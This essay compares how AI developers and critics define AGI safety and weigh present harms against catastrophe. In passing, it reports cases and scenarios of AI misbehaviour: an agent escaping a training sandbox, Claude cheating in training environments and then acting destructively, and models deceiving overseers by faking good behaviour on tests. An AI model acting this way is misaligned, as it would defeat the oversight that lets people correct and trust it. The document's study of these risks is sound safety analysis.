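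OpenAI now expects the first AGI to be one of a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the present system provides the best available evidence about the next one. Much of that evidence comes only from real use, because the public will use a model in ways that no tester thought of. A developer who wants the next system to be safe should therefore release the present one, watch what happens and fix what goes wrong. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

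This approach has considerable merit. Releasing each generation of a model keeps progress gradual for people outside the laboratory, which gives schools, courts and security teams a chance to adjust. If a developer instead built five generations in private and released only the fifth, the public would experience a sudden leap, even if progress inside the laboratory had been smooth.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that learning from released products also fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That doesn't make OpenAI's argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the premises carefully. The same article cites a report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft partly defined AGI by profits of at least $100 billion, so OpenAI still had a threshold for business purposes.

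### Where the argument would fail

The argument depends on capabilities growing without sudden jumps between releases. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He doubted that OpenAI could count on this, since some of its systems might differ a lot from earlier ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, lists five OpenAI releases that felt like jumps, including GPT-4 and o1. OpenAI itself calls models that reason in writing before they answer a "new paradigm", which seems at odds with gradual progress.

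Early failures must also resemble later ones. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its developer can see the failure, collect examples and train against them. But a model able to deceive its overseers might look better behaved than the model before it, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was safer. thezvi expects many present trends in AI behaviour to reverse in sufficiently capable systems, perhaps suddenly. He thinks safety methods may well stop working just when failures become more dangerous, since greater capability could cause both. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also found that misuse took unexpected forms, which shows that developers learn from deployment but suggests that misuse of the next model may surprise them too.

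Finally, people must be able to recover from the errors. OpenAI can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within hours, but it can't recall a pathogen or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. OpenAI and DeepMind differ more on this condition than on the one about jumps. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind also assume gradual progress, but they make an exception for harm too great to learn from. OpenAI's conclusion therefore requires both continuity and some confidence that the first serious failure will be small enough to recover from.

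Some effects of a release are irreversible even if the model is harmless. According to thezvi, ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a rush of interest and investment in AI, which had little to do with whether progress is continuous. In 2023, OpenAI included an unsafe race among the possible harms of deployment, but in its 2025 statement it presents ChatGPT as a detriment or a learning opportunity depending on whether one sees AI progress as continuous.

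Harm may also come before deployment, when developers cannot learn about failures by observing customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

OpenAI's policy is more cautious than the slogan about deployment suggests. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI says that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, and that it seeks to study dangerous behaviour in secure environments when it can't observe that behaviour in the world. It refers to its Preparedness Framework, a policy on testing for dangerous capabilities before release. It also acknowledges that a future model's risks may become unacceptable even relative to its benefits, in which case it might limit the model to trusted users, or release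 only tools and technologies that the AI had developed.

These provisions did not satisfy the critics Nolan interviewed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". He said gradual release could expose people to harmful capabilities before the developer had fully dealt with them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, thought the post was marketing. thezvi, who agreed with iterative deployment for the time being, argued that it works well only if the developer also uses it to learn when to stop. OpenAI's statement allows for stopping, but it does not describe what evidence would halt a release.

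### Three kinds of failure, from one person to humanity

OpenAI sorts failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. It says the risks of each kind range "from already present to speculative", and from harm to one person to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". The cases in the table are illustrations, mostly based on OpenAI's own examples.

| Kind of failure | OpenAI's description | A small case, possible now | A very large case |
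|---|---|---|---|
| Human misuse | People apply AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values | A scammer empties one person's bank account | A government uses surveillance and tailored propaganda to end free thought |
| Misaligned AI | AI acts out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent | An assistant cancels the wrong flight for its user | AI systems undermine human control for good |
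| Societal disruption | Rapid change has bad effects on people or the world | A translator loses her clients | Authoritarian states use AGI to pull ahead of democracies permanently |

DeepMind limits AGI safety to severe harm from misuse and misalignment. OpenAI also includes societal disruption and sets no minimum severity, so one cancelled flight counts as a minor instance of the same problem as a machine escaping human control.

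OpenAI also differs from DeepMind in judging misuse by the law and democratic values, not by the developer's intent. At least on paper, this covers harmful uses that a developer has approved, which DeepMind's definition leaves out. But thezvi objects that existing laws are a poor guide to a world with AGI, and that nobody has said what "democratic values" are. He points out that if someone assembles a new virus with an AI's help, people's main worry isn't whether it was legal.

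OpenAI's idea of misalignment also includes what DeepMind calls mistakes. Its examples include an AI whose actions for a user have unintended bad consequences, and OpenAI does not specify whether the AI knew the consequences would be bad.

This wide scope does not settle which risks OpenAI should work on first. The company says that it deals with each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today". The first criterion favours work on catastrophes, and the second favours work on chatbots, whose problems can usually be fixed now. Two teams at the company could therefore cite the same sentence to justify opposite budgets. DeepMind's narrower definition at least makes clear that some people are working only on the severe cases.

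### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of malicious use, then released a partial version, and released the full model months later. Nolan recalls that many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown or disingenuous, and that some people suspected a publicity stunt.

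In the 2025 statement, OpenAI used its release of GPT-2 to illustrate its old way of thinking, writing that it had treated the model with "outsized caution" because it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had taken part in the discussions about the release, disputed this account. He wrote that the company had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and that none of this had rested on a belief in sudden AGI.

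Brundage praised most of the statement, but the lesson OpenAI seemed to draw from the story alarmed him. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and a company needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Brundage has the better case on the history. He has a stake in it because he was involved in the decision, but OpenAI itself gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for holding the model back. That is an ordinary worry about misuse and requires no view about how AGI will arrive. By releasing the model in stages to see what people did with it, OpenAI was already following the approach it now advocates.

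OpenAI's chief executive has since come to accept much of Brundage's history. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) said that the concern about GPT-2 had led the company to discover iterative deployment, though he still called the concern "a misplaced worry".

Altman does say "in retrospect", which matters because nobody knew in February 2019 what people would do with the model. As thezvi argues, they turned out to do "nothing" with it, but the point of a gradual release is to find that out while the developer can still switch the model off. The harmless outcome doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, and one weak model is too little evidence for OpenAI to conclude that its fears tend to be exaggerated.

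### "Our principles" and the status of the Charter

Altman organises the April 2026 document around five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The abbreviation "AGI" appears only twice, once in the company's mission and once in a mention of other "AGI efforts". Under empowerment, Altman writes that OpenAI has a responsibility to minimise harm. He includes "preventing catastrophic harm", "minimizing local harms" and avoiding "corrosive societal effects" in a single sentence. He may be setting different standards, since he wants to prevent catastrophes but only to minimise local harms, but he puts both under the same responsibility.

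Altman's next sentence partly addresses Brundage's objection. He says OpenAI will err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax constraints as evidence comes in, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to loosen a safeguard. This also fairly describes how OpenAI handled GPT-2, so it is strange that the same document dismisses that worry.

The purpose of iterative deployment has also expanded. In 2025 it was mainly a way for a developer to learn, though it also gave society time to adapt. Altman now says that society has to understand and absorb each level of capability before the next, and that no laboratory can ensure a good future alone. If models make it easier to create a pathogen, for instance, the world will need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He adds that this is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company still has to make safe systems.

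Some of the press saw a retreat from AGI. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift from long-term risks towards problems for which AI companies already face criticism, such as the concentration of power. Desmarais's *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026) says OpenAI is less concerned with AGI than it used to be. OpenAI does use the term less, but it no longer sees AGI as a single event, so this needn't mean it is less worried. The document mentions both new pathogens and superintelligence, and Altman expects periods in which OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further".

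The new document does not repeat the Charter's promise to step aside for a safer rival. Desmarais also concludes from this that OpenAI will no longer do so, which goes too far. Altman's text does not mention the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, two months later. By early December, no press report had said that it had been removed. OpenAI therefore seems to have two sets of principles. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) says that the five new ones guide its work, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the old promise still binds it. Explaining the Charter's status would have been an easy first step towards meeting Altman's April pledge to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change.

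Even if the promise stands, OpenAI might never be able to keep it, because it would have to recognise a rival as safety-conscious. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that when an interviewer asked Altman in late 2026 whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he answered, "I don't know," and added that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either.

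### The word "safely"

In its annual nonprofit tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, gives the mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, drew attention to the change in *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, published in The Conversation.

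The word "safely" appears only in the 2022 and 2023 texts reprinted in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), although the article says every earlier filing contained it. The older texts do mention "safe AI technology". The mission statement in the new tax filing uses nearly the same words as OpenAI's 2018 Charter, but the Charter went on to say that OpenAI would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and the filing has no such sentence. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions and points out that the new one no longer mentions safety.

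Ebrahim takes the change as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of the safety of its products. The wording alone can't establish that, since a company can care about safety without putting it in its mission. In October 2025 OpenAI split into a nonprofit foundation and a for-profit company, and the foundation owns about a quarter of the company. Ebrahim's stronger argument is that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentions it. In October 2026 the mission on the foundation's website still didn't mention safety.

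OpenAI gave its own explanation in its announcement of the restructuring, not in reply to Ebrahim. Gioino quotes the company as saying that its "words and approach changed to serve the same goal", which was to benefit humanity. The company also said that its mission requires it to advance AI's capability, safety and positive impact together. The restructuring agreements give outsiders one way to check this by requiring the for-profit company to report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's adherence to its mission. In September 2026 the group wrote that the first report was due soon and that much of the relevant information was still not public.

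Ebrahim writes about safety with present products in mind, citing lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of psychological manipulation and wrongful death. OpenAI has argued since 2025 that AGI safety is continuous with the safety of present systems. It therefore can't easily answer, as a company with a narrow idea of AGI safety could, that its mission concerns AGI and that customer harm is a matter for another department.

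### The return of the threshold

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, make a threshold central again. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

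The reason they give is new. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they warn that people may be unable to control an AI that far exceeds their understanding, even if its developers have aligned it perfectly. This danger doesn't fit well into the three kinds of failure in OpenAI's 2025 statement. It involves neither misuse nor misalignment, and OpenAI's description of the third kind, societal disruption, was mostly about inequality, changing values and rival regimes. In his critique of the 2025 statement, thezvi had complained of this omission, arguing that people might hand over control bit by bit because each step benefits them, without any misuse or misalignment.

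The new proposal also changes the order of work. In 2025 OpenAI stressed releasing a system to learn how to make the next one safe. Under the proposal, a developer must demonstrate safety before going further, which is closer to DeepMind's position. The earlier and newer approaches are compatible if experience with one system can show that the next is safe, but that again depends on whether early failures resemble later ones.

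OpenAI favours measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. Perplexity might show that a new model is stronger without showing what harm it could do. Constantin notes that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen if one did not. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

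OpenAI makes one flat commitment. Constantin reports that the company would rather forgo superintelligence than let people lose control of the future to it. This commitment covers only the most extreme of the harms that OpenAI includes under safety. The "Safety" section of its June policy agenda lists the protection of young users alongside the security of frontier models, but OpenAI has made no comparable promise to give up a product if it can't make it safe for teenagers.

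## Anthropic and other developers that avoid or replace the term "AGI"

Some developers work on the dangers of AGI without calling the work "AGI safety". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, shares most of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's concerns. It calls the work "AI safety" and the systems it fears "transformative" or "powerful" AI. Safe Superintelligence, Microsoft and Meta have replaced AGI with "superintelligence", which means AI more capable than AGI. They use the word for quite different plans, and Meta names hardly any specific dangers.

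### Anthropic's two reasons for expecting catastrophe

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) begins by putting the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade above 10%. Anthropic reasoned that the computing power used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year and that AI systems had improved predictably with more computing power. It admitted that the estimate relied partly on intuition and that its own line of work might bias the estimate.

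Anthropic gave two reasons for alarm beyond the forecast itself, since a capable system isn't necessarily dangerous. One is misalignment. A chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and people overseeing a system more competent than any human expert would be in the same position. If the system's goals conflicted with theirs, they might not notice in time.

The other reason is that rapid progress would disrupt employment, the economy and the balance of power within and between nations. Anthropic thought this disruption could be catastrophic even if every AI system did what its makers wanted. It could also make the alignment problem worse, because companies or nations in a race might deploy systems they had no good reason to trust.

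This scope is wider than DeepMind's, although Anthropic didn't use DeepMind's term. It includes disruption, which is a structural risk, and DeepMind leaves structural risks out of its AGI safety programme. Anthropic also thought that "more innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations" could cause a catastrophe, while DeepMind mostly leaves mistakes to ordinary safety engineering. But deliberate misuse hardly figured among Anthropic's reasons for expecting catastrophe in 2023, and appeared beside toxicity in a list of "issues faced today".

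### Why the weight of present harms depends on alignment

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It described three scenarios:

- Optimistic: existing training methods are already largely sufficient. The main risks are larger versions of today's problems, such as toxicity and misuse, along with the effects of automation and shifts in international power.
- Intermediate: catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it.
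- Pessimistic: nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

In the optimistic scenario, Anthropic expected its work to reduce some near-term harms, and it might shift towards helping policymakers with structural risks. In the pessimistic one, its job would be to show that safety methods don't work and to sound the alarm. The right priorities therefore depend on a fact that nobody yet knows. By this reasoning, anyone who is confident that advanced AI will be easy to control should be working mostly on harms of the kind that already exist. (One can of course favour that work for other reasons, such as that those harms are certain.)

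The best and worst scenarios may look alike until very late, because a model that passes every test might be safe or might be capable enough to fake good behavior. Anthropic concluded that developers should act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence otherwise. DeepMind also argues for precaution, but mainly because some harms are too large to learn from. Anthropic put more weight on the possibility that reassuring evidence is misleading.

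Anthropic treated many present faults as alignment problems, in which an AI's behaviour departs from what its creators intend. These included toxicity, bias, unreliability, dishonesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a stated desire for power. Anthropic thought some of these might be representative of problems with human-level AI. But fixing all of them would not show that the same fixes would work later, since some problems may arise only once a system can deceive people or devise strategies they don't understand. OpenAI later argued much more confidently that experience with one system would help make the next one safe.

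Some of Anthropic's research matched this broad view. It counted removing bias from models as alignment research, probed models of different sizes for offensive outputs, and found that models could follow instructions to reduce bias and stereotyping. Anthropic was "very concerned" about the effects of rapid deployment on society in the short, medium and long term, but it also wrote that it did not believe "the systems available today pose an imminent concern". These statements are compatible only if "concern" in the second means something like catastrophe. Readers with a narrower or wider idea of safety could easily quote only one of them.

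### "Powerful AI" instead of AGI

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good AI could do, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he dislikes the term AGI. He finds it imprecise and thinks it has gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering".

He objects partly to how people in his field talk, and is put off by company leaders who describe the world after AGI as though they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He argues that a science-fiction tone makes outsiders take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what future is desirable. He does not object to the forecast itself on these grounds, and thought that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

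Amodei defines powerful AI by several properties. It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming and writing. It can do everything on a computer that a person working remotely can, with more skill than the most capable humans. It works autonomously on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, which absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

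Amodei's definition is in one way more useful than most definitions of AGI, because it includes the properties that make the dangers plausible. Millions of fast, autonomous copies might take over a country or put half its office workers out of a job, which one brilliant program answering questions one at a time could hardly do. Like the other definitions, though, it leaves a gap in measurement. Observers can count copies and time their work, but Amodei proposes no test for whether a system is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields.

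The term "powerful AI" also sounds more modest than it is, because it could describe products already on sale. On DeepMind's scale, powerful AI would be at Level 5, one level above the AGI that DeepMind plans for. Predicting powerful AI in two years is therefore a stronger claim than predicting AGI in two years.

Amodei's change of vocabulary has not taken him out of the AGI debate. *The AGI Mythology*, AI Now Institute's critical account of how companies revived the term "AGI", cites his geniuses in a data center as an example of the industry's imagery. In 2024, Business Insider treated "powerful AI" as his name for AGI. Anthropic has since adopted the term "powerful AI" and runs an institute to study how such AI will affect the world. The institute's research areas include jobs and the economy as well as misuse.

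### Five classes of risk

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay on the dangers, invites readers to imagine that the country of geniuses is real. Around 2027, 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world. What should the national security adviser of a major state worry about? His answer has five parts, which correspond to the usual terms as follows:

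- Autonomy risks are misalignment. The country has hostile or strange goals of its own and might dominate the world.
- Misuse for destruction is misuse in the usual sense. The country does as it's told, and a terrorist hires some of its geniuses to kill on a large scale.
- Misuse for seizing power is also misuse, but the danger is a concentration of power. A dictator or a company controls the country and uses it to dominate everyone else.
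- Economic disruption covers mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth, even if the country is peaceful. The concentration of wealth could also concentrate political power.
- Indirect effects are mostly structural risks. The world changes so quickly that something important breaks, such as people's sense of purpose.

The essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeared on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The warnings are still useful because they show what Amodei thinks safety has to cover.

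Amodei takes a middle position on misalignment. He disagrees with those who argue that a sufficiently capable AI will inevitably turn on humanity because almost any ambitious goal gives it a reason to seek power. He thinks this argument assumes that models pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models have many humanlike motivations picked up from human writing. But he expects some of the odd behaviour in AI models to be persistent and destructive, at first to individuals and later, as models become more capable, perhaps to humanity as a whole.

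One of Anthropic's experiments shows why Amodei finds this plausible. Researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by changing the instructions to invite cheating, so that Claude no longer had to see itself as bad for doing it. Critics say that such experiments entrap the model. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar unnoticed traps, and that this experiment used real production environments. His reply makes the risk credible but doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and he doesn't claim that it does.

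### Misuse by the owner of the system

Misuse, which Anthropic mentioned alongside toxicity in 2023, has since become much more prominent and now makes up two of the five classes. In the first, Amodei worries most about biological weapons. The people who most want to release a plague usually lack the skill, while those with the skill tend to have careers and a lot to lose. AI could remove this protection by guiding an unskilled person through the whole process. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

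Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that few violent people would choose a slow, tedious method that could infect them too. He would even bet against an immediate attack once many people could carry one out. But he considers this lack of motive "very flimsy protection" because it only has to fail once among millions of people over several years.

AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, some of them for state espionage, but Amodei gives them much less space in the essay. He explains that they are much less likely to kill people and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Here he ranks a future harm above a current one explicitly because the future harm would be larger.

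He is probably even more worried about large organisations using AI to seize power. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centers, and finally AI companies, which by implication include his own. A company could, for example, use its chatbot to brainwash its customers.

This class includes harm that the developer intends, which DeepMind's definition of misuse leaves out. An example is a government building its own AI to watch its citizens, which Amodei considers one of the worst misuses. He defends supplying AI to the intelligence and defence agencies of the United States and its democratic allies, but he calls it entirely illegitimate for democracies to use AI for mass surveillance of their own people or for mass propaganda. He treats fully autonomous weapons as a harder case because they can also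 help a democracy defend itself.

### Present harms as early signs

The thought experiment takes the perspective of a national security adviser, who would not normally bring up a biased hiring tool. It therefore leaves out many of the current harms usually listed, and discrimination has no class of its own. Job losses do, but Amodei places them mostly in the future. He predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and agrees that it probably wasn't displacing jobs yet when he wrote.

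Some harms to present users do appear, usually as evidence of larger risks. Amodei mentions "AI psychosis" (delusions that seem to develop or worsen in conversations with chatbots), suicides and romantic attachments to AI. He sees these as early hints that AI could make human life worse through ordinary business incentives, without anyone intending it. He also cites AI psychosis and AI girlfriends as signs of how much a propaganda system might influence people.

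He treats the sexualisation of children by some of today's models as evidence about the companies responsible rather than about the technology. He calls their negligence disturbing and doubts that they will be any more willing or able to control autonomous systems. He rejects another common complaint, writing that the water use of data centers isn't actually a problem.

The essay's stated subject is powerful AI, so its treatment of suicides as a warning of larger harms doesn't show that Anthropic cares about them only for that reason. One of its remedies, training models to have people's long-term interests at heart in a way that thoughtful people would endorse, would also help users now. But the essay doesn't indicate how much effort Anthropic should devote to harms that aren't signs of larger ones.

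In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi called Amodei's essay good in many respects but with major problems, and found it "entirely consistent" with what Amodei had said and done before. That seems right about Amodei's general outlook, but Anthropic's public emphasis has changed more. In 2023 the company saw no imminent concern in existing systems, and by January 2026 Amodei thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger".

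### Safe Superintelligence: safety in the nuclear sense

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and it intends to sell nothing before it has built one.

Sutskever has given the narrowest account of safety of any developer discussed here. GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence* quotes him as meaning "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". He made the remark to Bloomberg, according to Renbarger (2024) in *A Superintelligent Startup...Perplexity's Tricky Web Crawlers*. Internet companies typically use the name "trust and safety" for the teams that moderate content such as hateful posts. DeepMind regards that sort of work as a complement to AGI safety, but Sutskever excludes it from what he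 means by safety.

He also set a minimum standard: a safe superintelligence "will not harm humanity at a large scale", according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence*. He would also like it to be a force for good and to act on some key values. "At a large scale" is vague in the same way as DeepMind's "significantly", since neither specifies a number. Taken alone, the standard would also allow a superintelligence to do great harm to individuals.

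Safe Superintelligence's own statement describes safety and capabilities as technical problems that the company will solve together, through engineering and scientific breakthroughs. The company plans to increase capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The statement names no particular danger, such as terrorists with pathogens, systems that deceive their makers, or current harms, so it's hard to see how anyone could check whether safety is ahead.

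Sutskever's comments elsewhere are also in some tension with this. In an interview carried by the radio station WHBL, he compared the company's research to climbing a mountain. He said that at the top, everything we know about AI will change once again, and that the most important safety work on superintelligence will happen then. If so, the company can't do that work until its capabilities have advanced that far. He may mean only that researchers can't study superintelligence properly until they understand the new kind of system it requires. DeepMind suggests something similar when it leaves some problems for later, but it explains which ones.

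Having no products protects the company from commercial pressure to release something too early. It also partly explains the company's silence about current harms, since it has no chatbot that could mislead customers. But the company also learns nothing from ordinary users. If OpenAI's argument for gradual release is right, this approach is close to the worst way to introduce superintelligence.

The nuclear comparison supports Sutskever's contrast less than it appears to. Nuclear operators take small leaks and near misses very seriously, partly because a minor fault can reveal the cause of the next major accident. If AI is similar in this respect, some of the mundane failures he sets aside may deserve a closer look.

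### Microsoft and Meta: superintelligence with an adjective

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI and earlier co-founded DeepMind, set out Microsoft's plan in his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He uses "humanist superintelligence" to mean extremely advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He rejects the idea of a race to AGI and wants systems that stay within limits and tend to specialise in particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, rather than one unlimited, highly autonomous system.

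Suleyman focuses on loss of control and gives much less attention to terrorists or the harms of present products. A system that keeps making itself smarter would have to remain contained and aligned permanently, and he doesn't claim that anyone knows how to guarantee this. His main proposal is to avoid building such a system. On DeepMind's scales, he would accept very high performance but give up some generality and autonomy. This is more concrete than Sutskever's safety proposal, but it works only if specialised systems are useful enough that nobody at Microsoft feels the need to build a self-improving one. It also does nothing to stop rivals from building one.

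Meta has changed how it describes its goal. In October 2024 Business Insider reported that Google and Meta were working towards the same thing as OpenAI, AI that is "generally smarter than humans". In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised in a short memo, *Personal Superintelligence*, to bring everyone a superintelligence that would help them pursue their own goals.

Most of the memo is about benefits. The bad outcome that Zuckerberg describes most clearly is economic and political. Others in the industry might direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave people to live on a dole. He says little about safety. He expects superintelligence to raise new safety concerns and says that Meta must be rigorous about reducing them and careful about which models it releases openly. He doesn't specify the concerns, though the remark about open release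 suggests that misuse is one of them. The memo doesn't discuss current harms.

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about the risks of giving everyone powerful AI, which matters more than their different vocabulary. Zuckerberg thinks giving everyone a superintelligence prevents a few people from controlling it. Amodei also fears concentrated power, but he worries that universal access would help people who want to kill carry out bioterrorism. A plan for "personal" superintelligence needs to address this risk, and Zuckerberg's memo doesn't.

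### The developers compared

The term a developer prefers is a poor guide to what it includes in safety. Anthropic avoids "AGI" and covers more kinds of risk than DeepMind, which uses it. Among the three developers that use "superintelligence", plans range from limiting the AI's autonomy to giving the AI to everyone. The comparison below covers public statements, which differ greatly in length. If Meta's memo or Safe Superintelligence's single web page omits a problem, that doesn't prove the company does nothing about it.

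| Developer | Preferred term | Risks named | Treatment of current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AGI | Severe misuse and misalignment; leaves structural risks and most mistakes to others | Mostly separate from AGI safety, as part of wider responsibility work |
| OpenAI | AGI; increasingly superintelligence | Misuse, misalignment and societal disruption, from small harms to loss of human control | Part of the same work |
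| Anthropic | Transformative or powerful AI | Misalignment, misuse, seizure of power, economic disruption and indirect effects | Studies some directly; often treats them as early signs of larger risks |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | Large-scale harm to humanity, without specifics | Sutskever sets "trust and safety" apart from what he means by safety |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Loss of control over self-improving systems | Little attention in Suleyman's essay |
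| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Central control and replacement of workers; unspecified new safety concerns | None in Zuckerberg's memo |

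## The objection that catastrophic risk should not be a separate field

Google DeepMind separates its work on severe harm from most of its work on bias and privacy, and Sutskever excludes "trust and safety" from what he means by safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, argue against any such division. They want one field to cover everything from chatbots using slurs to an AI takeover, with researchers choosing problems by how much harm the work would prevent.

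### Two conceptions of AI safety

They call their proposal the Safety Conception. A research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment", regardless of how large the harms are or when they occur. The definition covers research on whether a bank's software treats minority applicants unfairly as well as research on whether a future system would deceive its operators.

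This definition is broad, but it doesn't cover every moral question about AI. Someone denied a loan by a faulty program may deserve an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision, even if the explanation prevents no further harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat this as a question of justice more than safety. They also leave out work on AI's potential benefits and most questions about who may legitimately hold power.

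The main rival to the broad conception is the Catastrophic Conception, on which AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers say they hold the broad conception but apply the catastrophic one. Philosophers call the concept people believe they are using the "manifest" concept, and the one that determines how they use a word the "operative" concept. For example, a grant-maker might sincerely say that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, but reject every application about bias on the grounds that bias isn't really a safety issue.

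Proponents of this objection cite how the field describes itself. Wikipedia's article on AI safety begins with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. A 2021 paper by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defines safety research as work to make machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and extreme risks. These examples show that the field emphasises catastrophic risks, but they don't quite show that it excludes everything else, since a field can emphasise one problem and still accept work on others.

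### Is "AGI safety" the narrow conception under another name?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini take Ngo's phrase "technical AGI safety research" to mean the whole field that others call AI safety, not a smaller field within it. They think he chose the phrase to signal that the field is about future catastrophes. They also cite a 2022 guide by the researcher Sam Bowman that uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably.

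They are probably right about Bowman but wrong about Ngo. Ngo dropped "AI safety" from his title because the term covered too much, which suggests he accepted its broad meaning and wanted a name for the part he was writing about. DeepMind similarly describes AGI safety as a complement to its other safety work.

Their argument doesn't depend on this reading. They object to anyone setting up a separate discipline for existential risks from advanced AI, whatever it is called. Calling the work "AGI safety" avoids taking over the name of the whole field, but the work is still separate. The objection applies less to OpenAI, because its 2025 definition of safety is close to the Safety Conception.

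### Two tests for a definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition of AI safety by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce the harm that AI does. A definition can help reduce harm because the boundaries of a field influence whose work researchers read, which projects get money and which experts politicians consult.

On the first test, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both, and a method for finding how users get around its safeguards works in either case. Defining AI safety as the study of future catastrophes would exclude much of this research, which everyone in the field regards as typical AI safety work.

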